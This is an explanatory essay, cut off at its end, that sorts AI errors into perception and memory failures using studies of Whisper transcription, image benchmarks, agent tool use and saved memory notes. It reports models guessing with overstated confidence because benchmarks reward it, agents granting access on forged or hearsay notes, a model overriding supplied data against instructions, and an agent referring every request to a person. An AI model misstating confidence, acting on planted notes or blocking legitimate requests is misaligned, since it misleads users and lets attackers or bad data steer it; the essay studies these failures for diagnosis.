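In December 2025, software that drafts police reports from body camera recordings wrote that an officer in Heber City, Utah, had turned into a frog. According to FOX 13 News' *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer*, the software had picked up the film *The Princess and the Frog*, which was playing in the background. Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026) retold the story in January.

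This looks like a perception error, because a person listening to the recording would probably have realised that some of the voices came from a film. But where the error occurred depends on how the software works. If one model transcribed the sound and another wrote the report from the transcript, the second may have received the film's dialogue with nothing to show where it came from. The first model would then have made the perception error, and the second would have worked correctly from a bad transcript.

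The error is fairly harmless because nobody is likely to believe that an officer became a frog. The police later staged a traffic stop so that FOX 13 News could watch the software at work. The software's report was fairly normal but still needed corrections, and mistakes in a normal-looking report are much easier to miss. Sergeant Keel, who gave the demonstration, says the software saves him six to eight hours a week, though careful checking would use up some of that time.

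Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) make a similar point about transcripts in *Careless Whisper*. A reader who sees "orchestra violence" can easily work out that the speaker said "orchestra violins". An invented sentence gives no such clue, and can permanently change the reader's impression of the speaker.

### Where the information gets lost

A language model processes text as tokens, small pieces it predicts one at a time. The software typically divides a picture into small squares, and a component called an encoder turns them into lists of numbers that the model can process alongside the text. Another encoder does the same for short slices of sound. Tool results are usually text already, often in JSON, a format of labelled fields and nested lists that programs use to exchange data.

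Information can be lost before it reaches the model. A microphone may be too far from the speaker, software may shrink a photograph until a decimal point vanishes, or it may cut off the end of a long log. In these cases the missing information was never in the model's input, so the model didn't misread it. An encoder can also blur a distinction in the file, such as that between two similar letters.

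Sometimes the information gets through the encoder but does not affect the output. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) studied Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, which sometimes writes sentences when nobody is speaking. The activations of its audio encoder contained information that helped identify these cases. This suggests that evidence of the problem reached the part of Whisper that writes the text but did not prevent the error.

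Roth's "analytical error" would cover most of these faults, but they need different fixes. A sharper photograph helps if shrinking the image removed the decimal point, but not if the model missed one that was still visible.

### Sentences that nobody said

Koenecke and colleagues tested Whisper on interviews with people who had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and with a control group. They divided the recordings into 13,140 segments of about a sentence each and ran them through Whisper in April and again in May 2023. They looked for segments where the two transcripts differed by several words and contained more text than the speaker had said, and checked these by hand. In one segment, the speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". The April transcript added a line about softened butter in a mixing bowl, and the May transcript added one about dipping sticks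 in egg wash.

Whisper invented text for 187 segments, or 1.4 per cent of the total. Of the 312 affected transcripts, 38 per cent contained something harmful, such as violence or a made-up illness. The rate of invention was 1.7 per cent for speakers with aphasia and 1.2 per cent for the others. Invented text was more likely in recordings with a larger share of silence or background noise. The true rate was probably higher, because the comparison would have missed any invention that was the same both times.

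By December 2023, Whisper still invented text on only 12 of the 187 segments. Speech recognition services from five other companies invented nothing on the same segments. But the researchers had selected those segments because Whisper failed on them, so the comparison doesn't show that its competitors never invent text.

Later tests use recordings that contain no speech, so any text the model produces is an error. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a finding by Barański and colleagues that Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3 per cent of such recordings. Aparin and colleagues measured 86.88 per cent for the same version on a different set of recordings, so the result evidently depends heavily on how researchers run the test. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that the newer systems Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each produced text for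 25.2 per cent of files containing only noise, and Funasr-ASR, also newer, did so for 29.3 per cent.

These figures cannot be compared with Koenecke and colleagues' 1.4 per cent, which comes from real interviews. They are most relevant to recordings with long gaps in the conversation, such as those from a body camera left running.

### Pictures that people find easy

*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 2,876 questions about images that ordinary people can answer by looking. Three people had to answer each question correctly for it to enter the test. The researchers removed questions that a model could answer without the image, as well as those that were too easy for current models. Each model had three attempts at every question, and one correct answer was enough to pass.

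GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 65.6 per cent of the questions, followed by Qwen-3.8-Max with 63.9 per cent. Results varied widely between skills. GPT-6 Astra passed 83.4 per cent of the questions about fine visual differences but only 27.5 per cent of those about counting, which was still the highest counting score. Because the researchers had removed the easy questions, these scores exaggerate how often models misread ordinary pictures, but allowing three attempts makes the models look more reliable than they would with one.

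Repeating a question can expose some misreadings but make others look more certain. In one example, an image contained 106 rings of a certain colour. Four models gave totals between 16 and 171, and each changed its answer at least once. In another, a cartoon speech bubble contained the letters "cirto", which all four models read as "Grito", Spanish for "shout", on all three attempts.

Even "Grito" may not be a perception error. Su and colleagues describe it in one place as reading the expected word instead of the actual letters, and in another as noticing a misspelling and correcting it. In the second case, the model read the letters correctly but didn't follow the instruction to extract the text. Asking the model to list the letters one by one would help distinguish the two. Su and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong answer in their test can also come from faulty reasoning, a misunderstood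 question or an error by the model that grades the answers.

### Tool results

Barke, Goyal and colleagues at Microsoft examined 170 failed agent runs by hand for *AgentRx* (2026). For each run, they identified the first failure from which the agent did not recover and assigned it to one of nine categories. The most common was "Misinterpretation of tool output", which accounted for about 52 of the 170 runs, and for between 20.5 and 34.1 per cent of failures depending on the group of tasks. In one run, an agent reported that a shop had 11 T-shirt options, although the product data it had just received gave a different number.

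These figures come only from failed runs, some of which used older models such as GPT-4o. The category also includes bad reasoning about results the agent read correctly, so it is broader than perception errors.

In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested reading and acting separately. They took 19,663 situations from agent tasks and asked each model to choose the next action. They also asked factual questions about the same situation, such as whether the last action had succeeded or what the agent was carrying. They mainly studied fast models that pick from a list of actions without writing out reasoning, but included GPT-6.1, which does reason, for comparison.

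GPT-6.1 answered all the factual questions correctly in 94.3 per cent of the situations. About 85 per cent of its wrong actions came in situations where it had all those facts right. The more accurate models generally made a larger share of their errors in such situations. So when a capable agent does the wrong thing, misreading may not be the most likely explanation. Some of the 85 per cent could still involve misreading, because the questions may not have covered every relevant fact.

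### Misreading an input and accepting a bad one

Suppose a user shows a model a picture of eight rings, says there are only four, and then asks a question. If the model answers as though there were four, it may have miscounted the rings, or it may have seen all eight and gone along with the user.

In *Can Large Multimodal Models Actively Recognize Faulty Inputs?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) built a test called ISEval by planting seven types of fault in the text of questions about images, including contradictory conditions, missing information and misused terms. Each faulty question came in two versions, only one of which told the model to check for errors. That instruction raised the share of faults identified from 4.71 to 55.14 per cent for GPT-4o and from 21.95 to 57.72 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

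The images were the same in both versions, so the models could often detect faults that they let pass when they weren't asked to check. An inability to read the input can't explain those cases, though it may explain some of the faults that the models missed even when told to check. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better, but an investigator can still use the comparison. Asking "How many rings are in the picture?" without the false statement shows whether the model can count them.

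Agents can also read an error message correctly and be misled by its advice. In *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, Xu and Wu (2026) gave five OpenAI models tasks in which a tool call failed. In one group of tasks, the agent's login had expired, but the agent had a tool for logging in again and had used the necessary credentials earlier in the conversation. The agents completed 82 per cent of these tasks when the message stated only the cause, but 45 per cent when it also included an instruction to run a terminal command, which they could not do. GPT-6 Astra's completion rate fell from 75 to 6 per cent, and it usually left the user to fix the problem.

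The agents had understood the message, but it was written for human developers with a terminal. Replacing the command with the name of the login tool raised completion to 84 per cent. False documents, such as the forged invoice mentioned earlier, raise the same issue.

### How to test for a misreading

In an invented example, a nurse photographs a bottle labelled 0.5 mg and asks a model whether the dose suits a patient. The model replies that 5 mg is too much.

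1. Save the exact input the model received, after any shrinking, cropping or shortening. Check whether a person can read the decimal point in that copy.
2. Start a new conversation with the same image and ask only for a description, such as "Copy out the text on the label, character by character." Repeat this several times.
3. Change one detail that should affect the answer, for instance by editing the label to read 0.7 mg, and ask the original question in another new conversation. As a control, change something irrelevant, such as the colour of the cap.
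4. Restore the original image, add the sentence "The label reads 0.5 mg", and ask the original question again.

| Step | Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Saved input | Nobody can see the decimal point | The information was lost before it reached the model |
| Description | "5 mg" every time | The model misreads the label |
| Description | "0.5 mg" every time | The model can read the label, but may not have done so in the original task |
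| Changed detail | The model now objects to 7 mg | It uses the printed number but misses the decimal point |
| Changed detail | The model still objects to 5 mg | It is not relying on the printed number, and may be using a remembered dose |
| Correct reading supplied | The error disappears | The misreading probably caused it |
| Correct reading supplied | The error remains | The main fault is probably in the reasoning or the reply |

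For an agent, the saved input has to include the tool results. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) shows how to use them. The agents ran computer simulations to answer questions, and the researchers kept complete logs. They checked whether any of an agent's simulations had produced the right value, whether the agent had seen that value, and whether it had given it as the answer. An agent can have misread the value only if it saw it. Some agents answered correctly without ever having seen the right value, so a correct answer doesn't prove that an agent read the value.

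The description comes before any request for a conclusion because an earlier answer can influence a later one. However, asking the model to copy out the label may make it read more carefully than it did the first time. Changing a detail of the input avoids this problem because the question stays the same.

### What happens when one detail changes

*VisualFLIP* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the method on 24 models. It has 687 pairs of images in which a small change, such as adding an object or moving the end of a path, alters the correct answer to the same question. Its main measure of failure, the collapse rate, is the share of pairs in which the model gave the same answer to both images, counting only pairs where it got at least one right. A model that gets at least one image right in 80 pairs and repeats its answer in 20 of them has a collapse rate of 25 per cent.

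The rate was 5.8 per cent for GPT-5.5 and around 50 per cent for many of the weaker models. In further tests, the models repeated themselves most often when the change was small, so an investigator who makes a subtle edit should also try an obvious one.

For some models, showing the second image in a new conversation makes a large difference. When Qwen3.6-Plus was given the two images in separate conversations, it repeated its answer in 6.8 per cent of the relevant pairs. When it was given the second image after answering a question about the first, it repeated its answer 39.2 per cent of the time. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figure rose only from 10.1 to 11.4 per cent.

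The test also needs irrelevant edits as a control. Qwen3.6-Plus changed its answer after 96 per cent of relevant edits and 2 per cent of irrelevant ones, so a changed answer is good evidence that it detected the detail. GPT-5-mini changed its answer after 81 per cent of relevant edits but also after 40 per cent of irrelevant ones, so a single changed answer from that model is weak evidence.

Zhu and colleagues caution that a repeated answer does not show why the model gave it. It may have failed to see the change, relied on something it remembered, or followed a habit of language.

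### Does supplying the correct reading settle it?

A model that stops objecting once it is given the sentence "The label reads 0.5 mg" may have read the label correctly the first time. Li and colleagues created situations in which a few facts determined the right action. Some models could read all the facts and chose perfectly when given only those facts, but did 20 to 45 percentage points worse when they had to both find the facts and choose the action from the full record. Giving them their own answers to the factual questions recovered 15 to 28 points.

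The added text therefore helped models that had already read the facts correctly, apparently by making those facts easier to combine. An error that disappears at the fourth step is good evidence of a misreading only if the model also got the description wrong at the second step.

In situations from the original tasks, giving the systems correct answers to the factual questions raised accuracy by at most 7 points for all but two of them. In one set of household tasks, telling the model JEV its next sub-goal raised its accuracy by 16 points, while no set of facts raised it by more than 5. Reading its input better would not have helped JEV much there, because it didn't know what to do next.

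### Better inputs

If the saved copy is unreadable, the obvious remedy is a sharper image, a closer microphone or a complete log. How much extra detail helps when a person can already read the copy is less clear. Su and colleagues ran some models on full-size images and others on smaller versions, but did not compare the same model on both. Zhu and colleagues tested five small models further trained to use image tools, such as zooming in. These models had collapse rates of 42.6 to 53 per cent, compared with 53 per cent for the model they were built from, and still answered few pairs correctly.

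Speech recognition has improved more clearly. Aparin and colleagues adjusted Whisper's activations while it ran, which reduced the rate of invented text on recordings without speech from 86.88 to 27.33 per cent, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports a reduction of more than 80 per cent with no loss of accuracy.

Long tool results are often better processed with a program than read directly. *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (Kate, Rizk and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 1,298 questions about JSON data that averaged tens of thousands of characters. The best accuracy was about 77 per cent, and accuracy generally fell as the data grew longer. When a question required selecting or adding up entries, every model did better by writing a short program to process the data than by reading it directly. For looking up a single value, 10 of the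 15 did better by reading directly. These models are now old, but a correctly written program will still count every item in a list.

### A second reading

Koenecke and colleagues found invented sentences by transcribing the same recording twice and comparing the results. This takes little effort and doesn't require knowing what the speaker said, but it works only when the errors vary between runs. It would not have caught "Grito", which four models from different companies produced in all twelve runs.

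A second model may also have learned from the first. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out that developers trained Distil-Whisper and Kotoba-Whisper on Whisper's transcripts, so these models may have inherited some of its faults. A person, a barcode scanner or a program that recounts the entries is a more independent check than another model of the same kind.

The second reader should not see the first reader's answer. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied groups of models that discussed a question over several rounds. Many failures appeared in the second round, after the models had seen one another's answers and begun to agree too early. Increasing the group from three models to seven did not significantly reduce failures. Letting the models look up evidence cut the failure rate on two sets of questions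 from 74.6 to 36.4 per cent. The study used text questions rather than misread images, but its results suggest that checking the source again helps more than getting another opinion.

### Links back to the source

Checking a claim is much quicker when it links to a moment in the recording or a line in the file. With a timestamp beside the sentence about the frog, the officer in Heber City could have gone straight to the film's dialogue. Barke and colleagues built a similar aid for agent logs. Their system generates checks, such as recounting the T-shirts in the product data, and lists each violation with the evidence for it. A model that used this list located the decisive failure 75 per cent more accurately, on average, than earlier methods.

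The link can be wrong. Su and colleagues show a model that reportedly answered a question about a table of mobile phone masts correctly but cited the wrong place in the table as its evidence. Someone has to open the link and check that the source supports the claim. Even a correct link doesn't prove that the model used that passage, but it lets the reader check the claim without relying on the model.

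## Memory errors: wrong recall from training and from saved notes

When a model answers from its weights, the reader has no passage to check. The weights do not fade once training ends, and a note that an agent saved in March reads the same in June, so Roth's claim that machines do not suffer from memory loss is true of language models in a narrow sense. But they have versions of three other problems that affect a witness's memory. The witness may never have taken in the fact, may be unable to recall it when a lawyer asks, or may remember a rumour as something they saw.

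AI models have two separate memory stores, the weights and any notes that an agent saves between sessions. An investigator has to infer what the weights contain from the model's answers, but can read the notes and compare them with the conversation they came from.

### Facts that appear only once in training

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

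Kalai and colleagues trace such errors to the first stage of training, in which the model learns to imitate text. A model can learn spelling from patterns in other words, but it can't work out Kalai's birthday from other people's birthdays. Their proof treats the model as a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. It shows that the model's rate of false statements is at least about twice this classifier's error rate. No pattern separates true birthdays from false ones, so the classifier does badly on birthdays missing from the training data, and the model generates false ones.

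The paper uses the singleton rate to estimate how much is missing. This rate is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples. Suppose the data contains ten sentences about birthdays. Six give Einstein's, two give a local mayor's, and two other people have one sentence each. The singleton rate is 2/10, or 20 per cent. The idea comes from Alan Turing, who used the share of observations seen only once to estimate the chance that the next observation will be something new.

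For facts with no pattern, the following bound holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the singleton rate, E is the smallest number of wrong answers for any question (364 for birthdays), and N is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration by comparing how often the model produces statements it rates above the threshold with how often those statements occur in the distribution the training data came from.

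With a singleton rate of 20 per cent, 100 million examples and perfect calibration, the bound is 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146, or about 18 per cent. With a million examples, the third term grows to 0.118 and the bound drops to about 8 per cent. The usual summary, that the error rate is at least the singleton rate, is therefore a good approximation only for large datasets.

The bound applies to a model straight after this first stage. It does not prove that finished models must hallucinate, because later training can teach a model to reply "I don't know", which makes δ large. It also does not predict every error. Consistent with the bound, models rarely get a country's capital wrong, but they have often invented books and articles, even though most real publications appear in the data several times. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues,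 2026), the version published in *Nature*, suggests that this happens because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

### Why models keep guessing

Later training could correct most of these errors by teaching the model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers care about discourage this. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined in 2025, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit. If a model is 30 per cent sure of an answer, guessing earns an average of 0.3 points and abstaining earns nothing, so always guessing produces a higher score.

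They would tell the model in advance how many points it loses for a wrong answer. If the penalty is t/(1 − t) points, guessing has a positive expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, and the same guess, with a 0.3 chance of being right, has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8.

The *Nature* article gives a real case from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three-quarters wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained. Accuracy scores can therefore favour the worse model. The evidence that accuracy scores cause guessing is less direct, because the experiments changed the prompts and the scoring but did not train models under different rules.

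A confident guess can involve both a memory error and a sincerity error. A model that gives three different birthdays for the same person has no belief about the date under the working definition used here, so it is not lying about the date. But it may be misstating its confidence. If it switches to "I don't know" once mistakes are penalized, the incentive explains the false confidence, which is then a sincerity error.

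### Not knowing and failing to retrieve

A model can also answer a question wrong even when its weights contain the answer. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) asked three small open models each question six times. They counted a model as ignorant of the answer if it never gave it, and as knowing the answer if it gave it every time. They then asked the questions the model knew again with a different prompt.

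The models then got between 4 and 24 per cent of the known facts wrong, depending on the prompt. Error rates were highest when the prompt began with other questions and false answers to them. Even when told to give "entirely factual and precise" answers, the models got 4 to 12 per cent wrong. Given that instruction, Mistral placed the Java Trench in the Pacific instead of the Indian Ocean.

Errors on known facts were easier to correct than errors on unknown ones. Adding a request to be factual regardless of any issues in the text corrected between 9 and 51 per cent of the errors on known facts, but at most 3.2 per cent of those on unknown ones. *HACK*, a later study by some of the same researchers, reports that adjusting the models' activations reduced errors on known facts by as much as 22 per cent and errors on unknown facts by less than 8 per cent.

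Larger models store more facts but still have trouble recalling them. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They checked whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the article up to the word before the answer and asking it to continue the text or answer a question about the missing fact. They checked whether it could recall the fact by asking four questions without the article. Two questions followed the order of the text, such as where Oasis played their first gig, and two reversed it, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

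GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. They failed to recall about a quarter to a third of all the facts without written reasoning, and 11 to 12 per cent with it. To count as recalling a fact, a model had to get most of its attempts right on all four questions, so some of these failures involve facts that it could recall in only one direction.

Rare facts were the hardest to retrieve. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5 per cent of the facts from the most visited pages and 94.5 per cent of those from the least visited. Of the facts it had stored, it directly recalled 84.6 per cent of the popular ones but only 63.3 per cent of the rare ones. Reverse questions were also harder than direct ones, but not when the models could choose from a list of answers. This suggests that the models had stored the connection and could recognise it, but had trouble producing it. Models may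 do worse on facts from outside Wikipedia, because Wikipedia covers fairly prominent facts and developers are likely to include it in training.

A model can also answer wrongly when retrieval works. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) had models choose between two candidates and separately asked them about two facts, one that ruled out the wrong candidate and one that fitted the right one. In one setting, Claude answered both factual questions correctly for about 61 per cent of the choices it got wrong. Ignorance of both facts accounted for at most 5.5 per cent of errors. Reminding a model of a fact it can already state may not help much if it has trouble applying that fact.

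Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, propose a test that needs no access to the training data. They reword a question without adding hints, and vary the instructions and the randomness of the output. If any version produces the right answer, they treat the knowledge as accessible. Two small models gave the right answer in at least one version for 62 per cent of the questions they had originally got wrong. They got another 36 per cent wrong in every version, and expressed uncertainty in at least one version of the remaining 2 per cent.

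The 62 per cent figure may be an overestimate. Gemma answered the typical recoverable question correctly in only 17 per cent of rewordings, and Llama in 13 per cent. When a question has few plausible answers, one success in many attempts can be luck, so counting how often the right answer appears is more informative than checking whether it ever does.

### The remembered answer to a changed question

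People asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark tend to answer "two", although they know that it was Noah's ark. Psychologists call this a semantic illusion, and Kim and colleagues use the term for errors that rewording can correct. A model can make the same mistake with a puzzle that appeared many times in its training data, such as the riddle that asks whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. If someone asks it to compare two pounds of feathers with one pound of lead and it replies that they weigh the same, it has recalled the answer to the original riddle.

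Test questions that leak into the training data cause the same trouble. A model may solve a published arithmetic problem because it has seen the solution, then give the old answer after an examiner changes one of the numbers. Its original score would then reveal little about its arithmetic. This is one reason to keep part of a benchmark private, as MASK does.

Remembered facts can also displace data in the input. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) gave models deliberately false data and told them to use nothing else and keep every value exactly. Given 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain, Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the true year. It also rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl because Kryl had not yet been born, so it had evidently read the date correctly. Such corrections would be welcome if the user had mistyped,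 but here they broke the instructions.

Errors about pictures are harder to classify. Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, altered familiar images, such as by adding a fourth stripe to the three-stripe Adidas logo, and asked models counting questions about them. Average accuracy was about 17 per cent. Telling the models to check their answers or rely only on the image raised accuracy by about two percentage points, and printing the brand's name in the picture lowered it. Newer models such as GPT-5.5 do much better than these 2025 models on altered images in general.

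If the model answered from its knowledge of the logo, "recalled the wrong thing" is the better description of the error, and a sharper picture won't help. The rule that separates perception from memory would make this a perception error because the fourth stripe is in the input, but that classification is right only if the model tried to read the input and failed.

An investigator can decide by showing the model something equally hard to count but unfamiliar, such as four plain bars with the same size and spacing as the stripes. If the model counts the bars correctly but still reports three stripes on the logo, the error probably comes from its memory of the familiar design. If it miscounts the bars too, perception is the likelier cause. The wrong answers are also evidence, because a model that relies on memory should keep answering "three", while one that can't resolve the stripes should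 sometimes say five or six. Some cases will remain mixed, because a model is more likely to rely on memory when the image is blurred.

### Rumours saved as facts

Agents that work over several sessions often use memory software, which extracts "facts" from a conversation and stores them for later. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested two such products, mem0 and LangMem, with casual remarks such as "a user mentioned Alice was promoted". For all five phrasings, both products stored a confident statement that Alice was an administrator. A third system avoided this by saving each message word for word.

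Kwon then had agents decide who could use restricted resources. Alice was only a viewer, but a note wrongly listed her as having an administrator's clearance. The table shows the percentage of requests that each agent wrongly granted.

| Wording of the note | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States that her clearance is "admin" | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
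| Adds that a user said so | 81 | 47 | 79 | 81 | 81 |
| Adds a forged "system of record" | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| Says she is "probably" an admin | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 24 |
| Says her status was "never verified" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 81 per cent reflects the mix of requests in the experiment, so the differences between rows matter more than the figure. Expressing doubt made a large difference, while naming the source made little, except for Haiku. The word "reportedly" barely helped, since four of the five models granted as many requests with it as with the flat statement. In the explanations Kwon examined, GPT-4o-mini and Llama never treated "reportedly" as a sign of doubt. Sonnet pointed out in 18 of 19 cases that nobody had verified the clearance, then granted the request anyway. It had recognised that the evidence was weak, so its mistake was one of judgement.

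An outdated note can cause the same error without anyone planting a false one. In another test, Alice really had been an administrator but had lost the role in a session that the memory software did not process. The agent wrongly granted 69 per cent of requests with mem0 and 75 per cent with LangMem. When the same conversation included the correction, both products updated the note and the agent granted none of the requests.

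It makes sense to count these cases as memory errors, even though the agent reads its note correctly and a false input is not itself one of the four errors. The note is the system's own record of an earlier conversation, so writing and reading it can be treated as parts of one act of recall. If an outsider plants a false note and the software stores it accurately, the case is closer to the forged invoice.

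*FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) examines how often notes lose this information. The tool of that name compares a stored note with the original text and flags missing hedges, sources, negations, conditions and dates. It flagged five of the eight notes that mem0 made from hedged rumours. mem0 turned one rumour, that Alice "now has admin access after the reorg", into a promotion "around late July or early August 2026", though the original remark mentioned no date.

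A flagged note may still be accurate, and the failure is much rarer in some settings than in others. Among 20 bad notes from conversations built to contain hearsay, 11 (55 per cent) had lost a hedge, a source, a negation or some other limit on the claim, compared with only 2 of 29 bad notes (7 per cent) from business emails. The other 27 email notes contained claims that were wrong, invented or inferred. For instance, one email asked Lynn and Steve whether the logistics department could produce a report, and the note recorded that they worked together in logistics. The exact rates are uncertain because one person labelled the emails and agreed with his own earlier labels only 70 per cent of the time. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that an assistant that stores hearsay needs different checks from one that files emails.

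### What repeated answers can reveal

Asking a question several times helps to expose guesses, but counting different wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", as different answers would exaggerate the disagreement. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) addresses this by sampling several answers, grouping those that imply one another, and measuring how widely the answers are spread over the groups. In the simplest version, the semantic entropy is −Σ p ln p, summed over the groups, where p is the share of answers in a group.

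Suppose that five out of ten answers name one city, three name another and two name a third. The entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 1.03. If all ten name the same city, it is zero, whether or not the city is right. The method therefore misses a falsehood that the model repeats every time, for example because it learned a common misconception. Farquhar and colleagues designed it for arbitrary errors, which they call confabulations. (Confusingly, Kim and colleagues use the same word for errors that no rewording corrects.)

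A model can answer a question wrongly every time without repeating the same answer. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Kalai's birthday, which would produce high entropy. Giving the same wrong date three times would be more dangerous, because the entropy would be low.

Other measures of uncertainty also miss errors. Kim and colleagues tested seven detectors that rely on uncertainty, some using the model's words and others its activations. When the models were not invited to admit uncertainty, the detectors missed about a third of the persistent errors and about the same share of the recoverable ones. When the models could say "I don't know", far fewer persistent errors remained, but the detectors missed half of them. The detectors gave their highest scores to answers in which the model had already said it was unsure, where readers least need a warning. Detectors that used activations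 were the best at finding persistent errors.

*HACK* describes a particularly difficult group of errors, in which the model has the right answer stored but gives a wrong one with high certainty. Methods that worked well on average failed disproportionately on these cases. Probes trained to find them outperformed the general methods by only 1 to 5 per cent.

### How to test for a memory error

In an invented example, a shop's AI assistant tells a customer that a boiler has a ten-year warranty. The manual, which was not in the input, gives seven years. The assistant also keeps notes on the shop's customers.

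1. Start a new conversation without the notes, supply the relevant page of the manual and ask again. If the model now says seven, it can use the right information when it has it, and faulty recall probably caused the error. If it still says ten, the trouble may lie in reading or reasoning, or a remembered figure may be overriding the page.
2. Take the manual away and ask about ten times, in a new conversation and with different wording each time. If seven comes up regularly, the model has stored the fact but has trouble retrieving it. Several different wrong figures suggest a guess. If the answer is always ten, the model may have learned a wrong figure or be recalling another boiler. If it says it doesn't know, the notes become the main suspect.
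3. Put the manual back with the warranty changed to five years. A model that now answers seven or ten is relying on something it remembers. As a control, make the same change in the manual for an invented boiler, which the model cannot remember.
4. Find the saved note and the message it came from. The note may read "The boiler has a ten-year warranty" when the customer had written "I think the salesman said ten years".

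The second step may not need many rewordings. Kim and colleagues found that classifications based on about ten agreed well with those based on thirty. But researchers often skip this step. Of the 91 papers on hallucination that Kim and colleagues reviewed, 15 per cent concluded that models needed outside knowledge, and most of those had never checked whether different wording or settings would correct the error. Giving a model the manual isn't enough to identify the cause, because the manual would correct the answer whether the model had forgotten the warranty or had never learned it.

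Notes need careful comparison with their sources, since a reader may check only whether the main fact survived. In *FACTWASH*, Kwon asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether each of 44 notes would mislead a later reader. The model missed 14 of the 20 misleading notes, often on the grounds that the note preserved the key information. The tool's fixed checks caught 19 of the 20, although about a quarter of their flags were false alarms. On unfamiliar phrasing, however, the fixed checks caught as few as 29 per cent of the problems, since no list of phrases can cover every way of marking a claim as hearsay.

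### Looking it up, abstaining and keeping better notes

A model can often recall a fact that it has stored but can't readily produce if it is allowed to reason first. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered 40 to 65 per cent of such facts in models designed to reason, compared with 5 to 20 per cent of facts the models did not appear to have stored.

The obvious remedy for missing facts is retrieval, which means searching for relevant documents and adding them to the input, but it can help less than expected. In Kim and colleagues' tests, methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected about 20 per cent of the persistent errors they detected, while other kinds of method corrected almost none. Kim and colleagues suspect that the added material often lacked the particular fact the model needed.

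When the fact can't be found, the model can abstain. Kalai and colleagues tested a simple version of this on SimpleQA in their 2026 article. Each model answered twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and gave no answer if they didn't. The percentages of wrong answers below are calculated from the article's scores.

| Model | Correct, before | Correct, after | Wrong, before | Wrong, after |
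|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 44 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 47 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 20 |

Wrong answers fell by about two-thirds for three of the models and by a third for Claude. Every model also lost some correct answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the change. Stating the penalty in the question also helped, even without the second answer. With a one-point penalty for each mistake, it raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18. But with penalties of three or nine points, all four models scored below zero without the consistency check, which is worse than if they had never answered.

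For saved notes, the timing of the warning matters. Adding an "unverified" tag to a confident mem0 note cut the share of requests wrongly granted from 72 per cent to between 28 and 52 per cent, depending on the model. Telling the agent not to trust the note stopped all wrong grants in the access test, but only because the agent referred every request to a person, even when the note was correct.

Kwon got better results by telling the model that extracts facts for the notes to keep hedges and sources as the user had expressed them. Wrong grants based on rumours fell from 45 to 10 per cent, and notes based on confident, well-sourced statements remained usable. This method does little against attackers, because they can state a lie confidently.

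A second source protects against both problems. When the agents could check Alice's clearance in a staff directory, the three models tested never approved a request they should have refused, and they still approved legitimate ones. The directory in that experiment was always correct, but one filled in from the agent's own notes would repeat any mistakes in them.

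## Sorting documented failures, case by case

The boiler warranty and the medicine label are made-up examples, so nothing about them is in doubt. Real incidents are harder to classify because the developer may have replaced the model, the surviving transcript may omit what the software passed to the model, and the people involved may have questioned the model in anger. The four cases below each come with a transcript, a first-hand account or a developer's post-mortem, but only one can be classified with confidence.

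An incident can also contain several misleading statements with different causes. The verdicts therefore apply to particular statements.

### o3 and the code it could not run

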